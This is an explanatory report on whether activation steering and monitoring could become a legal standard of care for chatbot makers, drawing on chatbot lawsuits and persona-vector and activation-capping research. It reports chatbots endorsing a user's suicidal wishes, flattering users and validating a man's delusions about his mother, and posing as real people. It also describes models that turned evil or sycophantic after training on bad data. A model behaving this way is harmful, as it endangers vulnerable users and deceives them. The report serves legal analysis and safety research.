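# Internal steering and monitoring as a legal standard of care for chatbot makers

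## Background: how courts judge a design and how a chatbot works inside

Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries that their products cause. In the United States, families and state governments are now using it to sue chatbot makers over suicides, delusions and acts of violence that followed conversations with chatbots. Many of these suits claim that the maker designed the chatbot badly, which raises the question of what the maker should have built instead. Researchers have recently come up with a new answer, which is to read the numbers that a language model computes while it writes and adjust them so that the model keeps to its intended character.

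*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a long conversation between Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that Meta lets anyone download, and a simulated user in emotional distress. The user grew attached to the model. Llama's early replies were cautious, but later ones described a special bond, and when the user wrote of wanting to leave the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea. The researchers then replayed the same user messages with activation capping, a technique that detects when the model's internal numbers leave the range typical of its default character and moves them back into it. With capping, Llama suggested that the user seek out other people and treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress.

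Suppose a company sells a chatbot built on such a model, knows of the technique but does not use it, and a real user dies after a conversation like this one. Whether the product was defective and whether the company was careless are separate legal questions, and the experiment alone is not enough to answer either. Lu and colleagues worked with three downloadable models, none of them among the most capable of its day, and they describe using capping in a commercial product as an open challenge. They also do not claim that the capped replies were the best way to answer a person at risk.

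### What a plaintiff has to prove

Negligence is carelessness that injures someone. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) divides a claim into a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link and an injury, and the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not. The design matters in deciding whether the company breached its duty. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024), a model instruction for juries, a designer is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonably careful designer would in similar circumstances. Jurors weigh what the company knew, or should have known, about the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it.

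Strict liability does not depend on how careful the maker was. New Mexico's jury instruction, NMOneSource's *13-1406. Strict products liability; care not an issue*, applies even if the supplier took all possible care, provided that the product carried an unreasonable risk of injury. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the doctrine to the middle of the twentieth century, when mass production had hidden factory methods from buyers. The standard case then was a soda bottle that exploded because of a hairline fracture. Lawyers call this a manufacturing defect, meaning that one item departs from its intended design.

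A chatbot seldom has a manufacturing defect, a flaw in individual copies, because every user of a given model gets the same software. A lawsuit is more likely to allege a design defect, a flaw that every copy shares and that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Failure to warn is a separate claim that the maker should have told users about a risk they would not see for themselves. A grieving family might claim a design defect because the chatbot's character drifts during long emotional conversations, and failure to warn because nobody told them that it could.

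All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that software has features of both goods and services. A person harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. Sharkey would have courts decide whether something is a product by the scale of the harm it can do instead of the old test of whether it is tangible, and AI would then count as a product.

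Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in any intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, called the risk-benefit test in California, jurors weigh the design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. In California, a plaintiff can prove a defect under either test, and a product can pass one and fail the other, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025). Other states choose and combine the tests differently.

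The choice of test affects how much internal methods matter in a case. A California judge must first decide whether ordinary people can form minimum safety expectations about the product. If they can, jurors rely on everyday experience, and the maker may not defend the design with expert evidence on its risks and benefits. What scientists knew is also irrelevant. A family that persuaded a judge to apply this test to a chatbot's encouragement of suicide could win without presenting any evidence about the model's activations. Steering and monitoring become relevant under the risk-utility test, where the parties must address what a safer design would have been and what it would have cost.

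They also enter through negligence, which differs little from strict liability in design cases. Choi observes that notions of reasonableness now govern most of product liability, strict or not. The remaining difference is that the jury examines the product in strict liability and its makers' conduct in negligence.

### Four notions that are easy to confuse

When lawyers argue over what a maker "could have done", they may have any of four things in mind.

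| Notion | The question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible alternative design | Was there a safer design that this maker could practically have used? | Prototypes; expert testimony on cost and side effects |
| State of the art | What safer designs did anyone know of, or know how to build, when the maker supplied the product? | Papers, patents and products from before that date |
| Industry custom | What do makers in this trade actually do? | Comparison with rival products |
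| Standard of care | What would a reasonably careful maker have done? | The jury's own judgement, informed by all of the above |

*Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (2015) notes that US courts also call a feasible alternative design a "reasonable alternative design." The term comes from the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential but non-binding summaries of the law. Under its 1998 summary, the plaintiff in most design cases must show that such a design existed at the time of sale. Courts have followed the Institute unevenly.

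Table saws show how much the four can differ. In April 2005 Carlos Osorio, who worked for a flooring contractor, was cutting a board on a Ryobi saw that his employer had bought for $179 when his hand slipped into the blade. At trial he relied on Stephen Gass, the inventor of SawStop. This mechanism senses contact with flesh, immediately stops the blade and pulls it down into the saw. Gass had developed it in 1999 and shown it to Ryobi in 2000, but no major power tool maker had adopted it. Osorio alleged that the makers were jointly holding off because the first to fit the brake would expose the others to more lawsuits.

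The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million. It found him 35 percent at fault, but he kept the full amount because it also found Ryobi liable for breach of warranty, which in Massachusetts plays the role that strict liability plays in other states.

Ryobi appealed, arguing that a saw with the brake would be larger, heavier and more expensive. Gass himself put the extra cost at up to $150, nearly the price of the saw, and conceded that wet wood could trigger the brake by mistake. Torruella (2011), writing for the federal appeals court in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*, still upheld the verdict. Jurors in Massachusetts balance five factors: how grave the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design is mechanically feasible, what that design would cost, and what the user would lose by it. The jury was entitled to weigh the added price and weight for itself. Under the ruling, a maker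 can lose for leaving out a safety device even if none of its main competitors use it.

But the judgment only required Ryobi to pay one man, without requiring anyone to fit a brake. A Chicago jury found for Ryobi in a similar suit by a carpenter named Brandon Stollings (Woodworker's Journal, *Ryobi Wins Table Saw Safety Litigation*). The Seventh Circuit later threw out that verdict because the trial judge had let Ryobi's lawyer make an improper argument about why Stollings's lawyer had brought the case (Justia, *U.S. 7th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*). In December 2014, jurors in Duluth, Minnesota, also cleared Ryobi and its affiliates, according to the companies' own law firm, Johnson & Bell (2014).

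The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2025) took up a possible standard for table saws in October 2011, six days after the Osorio appeal, but withdrew its proposal in September 2025, so twenty years after Osorio's injury no federal rule required the brake. Patents had complicated the question throughout. According to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*, some of SawStop's patents had expired by the time of the withdrawal, and the company had offered to share a key remaining one if the rule was adopted.

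Custom, then, does not excuse a maker, but it carries some weight. California's Supreme Court addressed the question in a 2018 case about a Toyota pickup without electronic stability control, which no manufacturer then fitted as standard on pickups. According to Justia's *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp*, the court held that a maker cannot escape strict liability by showing that it followed custom and so acted reasonably, but that jurors may hear about custom when they judge whether the product was as safe as it should have been. The court upheld the jury's verdict for Toyota. In negligence cases, too, juries commonly treat compliance with custom only as evidence of care.

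The standard of care also has an upper limit. Under the New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI 13-1410 NMRA* (2025), a manufacturer need not build in "the ultimate in safety", and jurors should consider whether it could have removed the danger without spoiling the product or making it unduly expensive. Choi reasons similarly about AI. Developers cannot excuse themselves because the whole industry lags, but the law would not expect them to adopt cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice. This is a serious obstacle to requiring a technique published in January 2026, though the obstacle shrinks as the technique ages and comes into wider use.

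### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot's core is a large language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its maker builds it in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to continue vast quantities of human writing, which also teaches it to write in the voice of almost any character. In post-training, the company narrows it to one character, a helpful assistant, using sample conversations, human ratings of its answers and sometimes a written set of principles. The company's control at this stage is incomplete. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes that even the people who shape the assistant do not fully know what it is, because much of its personality comes from associations in the training data that they do not directly control.

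Training produces a file of weights, about 70 billion fixed numbers for Llama 3.3 70B. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so a dangerous tendency in them is a design issue in the legal sense, even though nobody specified it.

When a user sends a message, the software splits the conversation into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama 3.3 70B and 64 in Qwen 3 32B, another model that Lu and colleagues studied. Each layer uses its weights and the earlier tokens to update the lists, whose changing numbers are called activations. The model uses the final layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The weights stay the same throughout, but the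 activations are new for every token of every conversation, which is why a model with a well-behaved default character can still drift away from it in certain conversations.

A maker can intervene at several places along this path:

- In training, it can change the data or the ratings and so change the weights. This affects every later conversation. It is not an internal method as the term is used here, because nothing reads or adjusts the activations once the chatbot is in service.
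- The system prompt is a set of instructions that the maker places ahead of the user's first message, for example on tone or on what to do when a user mentions suicide. The model processes it as text like any other. External.
- While the model runs, a probe, which is a small classifier, can read the activations and estimate whether something harmful is under way. Internal.
- At the same stage, activation steering changes the activations in order to change the behaviour. Capping is the kind of steering that acts only outside a set range. Internal.
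- An output filter is a separate program that checks the finished text and can block or replace it before the user sees it. External, even when the filter is itself a language model, since it has only the words to go on.
- Around the model sit the ordinary features of an app, such as age checks, limits on session length and notices with a crisis-line number. External.

Internal methods, unlike external ones, require access to the model's internals, which is why Lu and colleagues chose downloadable models. Many companies that sell chatbots rent the underlying model from a developer and exchange only text with it. They can write a system prompt and filter the replies, but they usually cannot read or change the model's activations. A plaintiff who says that the maker should have used capping may then have to sue the model's developer, a company the user may never have dealt with. Such a claim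 could still succeed. Sharkey notes that courts have extended strict liability to component suppliers, and argues that the developer of an underlying model may be liable for it as a defective part.

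## The chatbot lawsuits and what courts have decided so far

A claim against the company behind the underlying model has already survived an initial court challenge. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot app Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, where they had built language models before leaving to start the company. The case settled before trial, but in a preliminary ruling in May 2025 the court addressed most of the issues now disputed in dozens of suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

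### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with "Characters", which imitate celebrities, fictional figures or professionals such as therapists. Setzer began using it in April 2023, when it was still rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly with Characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of them sent him romantic and sexual messages. According to his mother, he grew dependent on the app within a couple of months, became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. On February 23, 2024, his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with a Character that urged him to come home to her, and killed himself.

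Besides those last messages, Garcia objected to the way the Characters talked in general. They stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", showed the dots that signal a person typing, and in many cases insisted that they were real people. She argued that this led her son to read too much into text for which nobody was accountable.

In *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death.

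Character Technologies argued that its app was not a product. Conway accepted that courts do not generally treat ideas, words or images as products, so she separated Garcia's allegations about content from those about design. The content allegations concerned the sexual nature of some conversations and what a Character had said about suicide, while the design allegations concerned missing age checks and reporting tools. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes her reasoning that even if the conversations themselves harmed Setzer, they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She concluded that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it.

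Garcia's negligence claim also survived, on the ground that the defendants had released the app, created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it. Her failure-to-warn claim survived too. Conway dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the internet-law scholar Goldman calls that dismissal a tiny victory for the defence.

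Google's role in the case affects who could be liable for a chatbot's lack of internal steering and monitoring. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), Garcia called Google a co-creator of the technology, while Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. Under Florida law, a plaintiff can hold a component's maker liable by showing either that the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or that the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and that this integration created the defect.

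Conway held that Garcia's allegations, taken as true, made Google a component maker. Garcia alleged that the app's underlying model was invented and first built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without the computing power Google supplied under a 2023 partnership. Conway held that it would not have been enough for Character Technologies to have used technology similar to LaMDA, a language model that the company's founders' team had worked on at Google. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped to distribute a defective product. Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety policies, and its employees had researched how such models might mislead users.

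Goldman worries that under this reasoning, any developer that lets others build on its language model could be strictly liable for what they build. The order is somewhat narrower, because Conway based it on Google tailoring its services to one customer's needs. A developer that rents the same model to thousands of app companies on standard terms is harder to describe as taking part in the design of each app. But it could still face a claim that the model itself is a defective component, for example if the model's character drifts in long emotional conversations, since every app built on it would have the same problem.

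No appeals court will review the judge's refusal to dismiss the case, which settled on January 7, 2026. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a refusal immediately. (FIRE is a free-speech organisation that backed an early appeal.) Other judges may find the order persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

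### The suits against OpenAI

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT presented itself as the only companion who understood him. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see, while it had seen everything. The family says that the chatbot was discussing suicide methods with him by January 2025, and that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped it.

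In November 2025, OpenAI answered that the death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed Raine's misuse of the platform.

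The misuse defence is weaker if the company could foresee the use. A maker has to design for foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and it is foreseeable that a distressed teenager would confide in a chatbot that invites conversation on any subject. The 100 referrals help OpenAI show that it had some safeguard, but the family can also argue that if there was reason to recommend help that often, the software might have done something other than continue the conversation. The messages that OpenAI's moderation system flagged matter for causation.

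Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. Four of the seven had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers claim OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative and dangerously sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too much. This allegation is more relevant to internal steering and monitoring than anything in Garcia, because it concerns a trait of the model that OpenAI might measure and adjust, and because the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knew about it.

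Two suits over a killing centre on the same trait. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to the lawsuits, ChatGPT had told him that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, that enemies were trying to assassinate him, and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court. About three weeks later, in December 2025, Emily Lyons sued in federal court for Soelberg's estate, claiming among other things that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate users.

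OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the Soelberg suit in favour of the state one, but he refused on April 13, 2026. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that led to Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that led to Soelberg's suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that failure to warn likewise depends on which risks the company knew of, and these may differ between harm to others and self-harm. Seeborg decided only that both cases could run at once and did not reach the merits. Still, his reasoning suggests that a court will consider a safer design separately for each kind of harm. If so, an experiment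 in which capping improved a model's replies to a suicidal user would be weak evidence that capping would have helped with a man who believed that his mother was his enemy.

Most of the state cases are now before one judge. California allows its courts to coordinate suits from different counties when they raise common questions. The February 3 *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated twelve suits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, whose suits were among the best known, opposed it. *Case Update*, from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups that represent the plaintiffs, reports that the original suits came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties and all alleged that GPT-4o was a defective product.

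At a hearing in July, the plaintiffs' lawyers said the proceeding had about two dozen suits and told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him (Focal News, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for schoolwork. His family says that after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot began acting as a philosophy mentor and raised existential ideas he had not asked about. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. In late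 March he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. The family alleges that the chatbot did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers.

The timing is important for any argument about steering. Setzer, Raine, Adams and Soelberg died before Lu and colleagues published activation capping in January 2026. Mathias Habib died about three months afterward.

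Three lawsuits against OpenAI in Florida allege that ChatGPT played a part in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In one of them, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later asked the federal court to dismiss all three, arguing that a chatbot's maker is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A company that could have used probes to detect a plan for violence from the model's activations, but chose not to, has a weaker claim that it could not have known. But if the gunman asked only for ordinary facts, there may have been nothing unusual to detect.

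### The states' suits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Rinkerman (2026) notes that Florida also named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, and that its attorney general had opened a criminal investigation into the company. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on October 14. The eight states' complaints share lawyers and long passages of text, but each state filed in its own courts, so nine state courts may now consider similar claims at the same time.

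Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reviewed the eight October complaints. The main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states say that ChatGPT assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse the company of rushing out new models with too little safety testing and collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The complaints also cite sycophancy and the models' imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

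To prove deception, a state has to show that what OpenAI told people about safety was false or misleading. It may not need to prove that a safer design existed. Internal methods could still be relevant, since a company that advertises a stable and trustworthy assistant might have to disclose that its own measurements showed the assistant's character drifting. Those measurements would be direct evidence about the company's advertising, but only indirect evidence about the assistant's design.

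### The safer designs that plaintiffs propose

To win on the risk-utility test, a family has to say what the company should have built. Plaintiffs have already given several answers in their suits, some stated outright and others implied by what they say was missing.

| What the plaintiffs say was missing | Where the point arises | Where a maker could act |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a conversation about self-harm | Habib | App or output filter, possibly on a probe's signal |
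| Alerting emergency services in a crisis | Habib | App and staff, possibly on a probe's signal |
| Effective age checks | Garcia; the states | App |
| Tools for reporting harmful conversations | Garcia | App |
| Warnings about the risks | Garcia; Soelberg | App and marketing |
| Less imitation of human speech and feeling | Garcia; the states | Training, system prompt or steering |
| Less flattery and validation | The suits of November 2025; Soelberg; the states | Training, system prompt or steering |
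| More safety testing before release | The states | Development process |

Nobody in these cases appears to have asked for activation steering, capping or a probe by name. Plaintiffs' lawyers have good reason to propose measures that a jury already understands, such as age checks and crisis lines. These are also easier to prove feasible, since other apps have them.

The gap still matters for the flattery claims. It is harder to say what a company should have done about a model that agrees too readily with everyone than to say it should have ended a conversation, and at some point OpenAI will ask the plaintiffs to be specific. They could point to a version of the model with different training, or to a stricter system prompt. Internal methods would give them another option, which a maker can apply to a finished model without retraining. The plaintiffs could add it later, because a complaint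 only has to make a claim plausible, and expert evidence on alternative designs normally comes afterwards.

### Product or service

*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". If Schulman accepts that description, the families lose their strict product liability claims. On December 1, 2026, Focal News still listed this as a central legal question in the coordinated cases, and no ruling from that autumn on OpenAI's objections to the claims has been found.

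OpenAI can cite a California decision in its favor. In *Social Media Cases*, in Los Angeles County Superior Court, young users blamed social media platforms for depression, self-harm and eating disorders. Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled on October 13, 2023, that the platforms were not "products" under product liability law. But she let the negligence claims proceed, holding that neither federal immunity nor the First Amendment barred them. Her ruling and Conway's are both early decisions by trial judges, and neither binds Schulman. He may give Kuhl's more weight because it comes from his own state's courts, but she was ruling on platforms that mainly carry what users write, while his case involves software that writes the replies itself.

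Goldman would go further than Kuhl and hold that nothing intangible is ever a product. He argues that product liability exists for physical goods, and that the plaintiffs are relabelling services to extend it. The families reply that design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, are exactly what defect law covers. Both positions have some merit. ChatGPT is intangible, and the company keeps running it as a service provider would. But its users are in much the same position as the buyers of mass-produced goods for whom courts created strict liability, because nobody outside the company can look inside the model.

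Internal methods would still matter to these cases if courts ruled that ChatGPT is a service. Such a ruling would leave the negligence claims standing, as it did in Los Angeles, but it would remove the consumer expectations test and with it the families' chance of winning without expert evidence. The families would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless, so what OpenAI could have detected or corrected inside the model would become more important to their case.

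### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what other people post there, which often ends lawsuits against internet companies early. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, so the law does not clearly apply to them. Daily Journal states flatly that the defence does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases.

The companies have made little use of Section 230, and Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* finds that it has not been central to the individual injury suits against AI companies so far. The law firm recalls two remarks from 2023 that may help explain why. When Senator Lindsey Graham raised the subject at a hearing that May, Altman seemed to distance his industry from broad reliance on the law. During the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v.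 Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law might not cover what generative AI produces. His remark was not a holding, so the question remains formally open.

The defence is strongest where users supply part of the content. On Character.AI, anyone can create a Character by writing a name, description and definition, and can then share it. If such a Character harmed someone, the company could say that another user was responsible. Garcia argued that custom Characters still rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. A claim about activations would strengthen that argument, because the activations arise in the company's model regardless of who wrote the description.

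### Design or protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, is a more serious obstacle than the dispute over products. A family can lose that dispute and still go to trial, but losing on the First Amendment might end its case. Character Technologies argued in January 2025 that the amendment bars tort claims against media and technology companies over allegedly harmful speech, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that if chatbot output is protected speech, most tort claims, including negligence, would fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's strict test for incitement to violence.

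In response to the objection, Conway first let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech. Courts had let businesses assert their customers' rights before, for instance when a beer vendor challenged a law that kept young men from buying its beer. She then asked whether the chatbot's output was speech at all. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media, which are both protected. Conway focused on *how* a chatbot resembles those media, because the Supreme Court had protected video games for communicating ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. The defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together do the same. She was therefore "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

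Her ruling left the question open, and her critics object even to that. Goldman thinks words strung together are obviously speech, and that the only sensible question is who is speaking. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that early decisions on a new medium can become defaults that last for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also calls the ruling a mistake. On the other side, the law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Law, in *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, that the Constitution does not automatically protect speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell a person to commit suicide.

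The critics are probably right on the narrow point that a chatbot's output is speech. Its replies convey ideas to readers, and it would be odd if a government could ban a chatbot from criticising it on the ground that no human wrote the words. But not every claim about a chatbot is a claim about speech. Conway's other distinction, between defects in the app and ideas within it, will matter more if a later court decides that the output is speech.

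That distinction is hard to apply to flattery. If a jury found ChatGPT defective because it flattered Soelberg, it would be unclear whether the jury had judged the chatbot's design or what it told him.

There is a good argument that a court that rules against sycophancy has judged a design rather than an opinion. Two users might give a chatbot the same thin evidence about a neighbour, one convinced that the neighbour is spying on her and the other convinced that the neighbour is not. A sycophantic model tells both of them that they are right. They cannot both be right, so anyone can see that something is wrong with the model without deciding whether the neighbour is a spy. The fault lies in how the model responds to the user's wishes, and it would show up in the same way on politics, medicine or the quality of somebody's poems, so a rule against it favours no opinion.

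Conway's order gives this argument some support. Garcia alleged that the defect in Google's component was the Characters' human-like manner, much of which consists of words on a screen, such as "Uhm." If a court can treat habitual stuttering as part of a design, it can presumably treat habitual agreement the same way.

The difficulty is in tying a chatbot's statistical tendency to the injury, because Soelberg's estate has to point to particular replies, such as the one telling him that he was not crazy. Those replies were harmful because of what they meant and because they were false. If people really had been plotting against him, the same words would have been sound advice. Goldman argues that the distinction fails because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also cites an Illinois ruling, *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which the court thought that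 calling the game platform Roblox "addictive" just meant that it was engaging, and that expression does not lose protection by having an effect on people. A company could make the same argument about a chatbot that people find warm and encouraging.

He also objects that design choices can themselves be expressive, whatever label they carry. A newspaper's layout is a design, and so is the personality that a company gives its chatbot. The Supreme Court has recognised that social media companies exercise a protected editorial function when they select and arrange posts, and an AI company could claim at least as much protection for the character it has trained.

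This defence works best if the maker chose the chatbot's character and wanted to convey it, which is awkward for the companies. Sycophancy is usually explained as an unintended result of training, and OpenAI would hardly want to tell a jury that it meant ChatGPT to flatter a deluded man. But if the company calls the flattery an accident, it sounds like a defect. Steering makes this dilemma worse, because a maker that can directly set the level of a trait has more editorial control over the chatbot's voice and less excuse for leaving the trait as it is.

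So the finding is partly about content, and the families will do best where they can keep it general. A court that followed Conway would probably let a jury consider evidence that the model agreed with users regardless of the facts, and that the maker knew and did nothing. It would be much more cautious about a claim that the chatbot should not have expressed a certain idea. Some of the Habib family's allegations are of that second kind. A chatbot that brings up Stoic philosophy is offering ideas found in any number of library books, however badly they suited a troubled 15-year-old. The allegation that the chatbot carried on as before when the boy asked whether he should kill himself is different, because it concerns the failure to respond to a danger and would not restrict discussion of Stoicism.

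The free-speech objection may be stronger against steering than against monitoring. Steering changes the model's words, or at least the character that produces them, so a company ordered to pay damages for not steering could argue with some justification that the state was telling it how its chatbot must talk. A monitoring probe that detects a crisis can bring in a human or display a helpline without changing what the model writes.

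## Activation steering: changing a model's behaviour from the inside

Activation steering means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations, or subtracting it from them, at one or more layers while the model runs. This takes only a few lines of code. It is harder to find a list that changes one trait, such as flattery, and little else.

### Extracting a persona vector

A persona vector is a list of this kind, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait. To find one, researchers make a model show the trait and then its opposite, and compare the activations. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, did this for eight pairs of opposite traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small downloadable model. For empathy, they took the following steps.

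1. Another language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in a pair told Llama to respond with compassion and genuine care, while the other told it to stick to facts and treat the person's feelings as irrelevant.
2. Haiku also wrote 40 situations, such as a close friend suddenly losing a job. Llama answered all 40 under each of the ten prompts, and the researchers stored its activations for the 400 replies.
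3. A third model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored every reply for empathy from 0 to 100. The researchers kept replies to the warm prompts only if they scored above 50, and replies to the cold prompts only if they scored below 50.
4. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each reply, and then over all the replies in each group.
5. They subtracted the cold average from the warm one. The difference is the persona vector, with one list of numbers for each layer.

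Subtracting the averages removes what the two groups have in common. Suppose a layer held only two numbers per token, and the averages were (6, 3) for the warm replies and (2, 3) for the cold ones. The persona vector would be (4, 0). The second number, which might track the topic, becomes zero because both groups answered the same questions. But the vector keeps every difference between the groups, including unwanted ones. If the warm replies happen to agree with the user more often, adding the vector may increase flattery as well as empathy.

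Karny and colleagues used their vectors to show people what personality a custom chatbot was likely to have before anyone talked to it. Participants in their online study misjudged eleven of fifteen traits when their predictions were compared with the model's activations. Someone who writes a Character on Character.AI may be just as poor at predicting the personality their description will produce.

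### Three uses

The method comes from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and four colleagues. They experimented on Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two downloadable models about a tenth the size of Llama 3.3 70B. They concentrated on three traits, which they called evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and also ran some tests on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

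The most direct use is to add or subtract the vector while the model runs. When the researchers added the sycophancy vector, the models flattered users, and when they added the evil one, the models talked about unethical acts. This showed that the vectors cause changes in behaviour. To test subtraction, the researchers first trained the models further on bad data. Even a dataset whose only flaw was wrong answers to maths questions brought out all three traits. Subtracting the vectors afterwards reversed these changes, but it could also lower the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

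To avoid that drawback, the researchers steered the model during training instead. They added the *unwanted* vector while the model was learning from the bad data. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the data, so if the added vector already supplies the evil tone, the weights shift less in that direction. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. The models largely kept their good behaviour, with little or no loss on MMLU. A maker that uses this method does not need to adjust activations once the chatbot is in service. The change is in the weights, so every company that rents the model gets the benefit.

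The third use is to screen training data. The researchers estimated how far each sample would push a model along a persona vector, and tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the samples with the highest sycophancy estimates became the most sycophantic. The method also caught samples that a language model filter had missed, such as some requests for romantic or sexual role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector. A company that trains its companion app on users' role-play might therefore be making the app more sycophantic without knowing it, and this check could reveal the problem before training.

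### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector describes one trait, which somebody has to name in advance. Lu and colleagues instead mapped the whole range of characters in each of three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and looked for each model's default character on its map.

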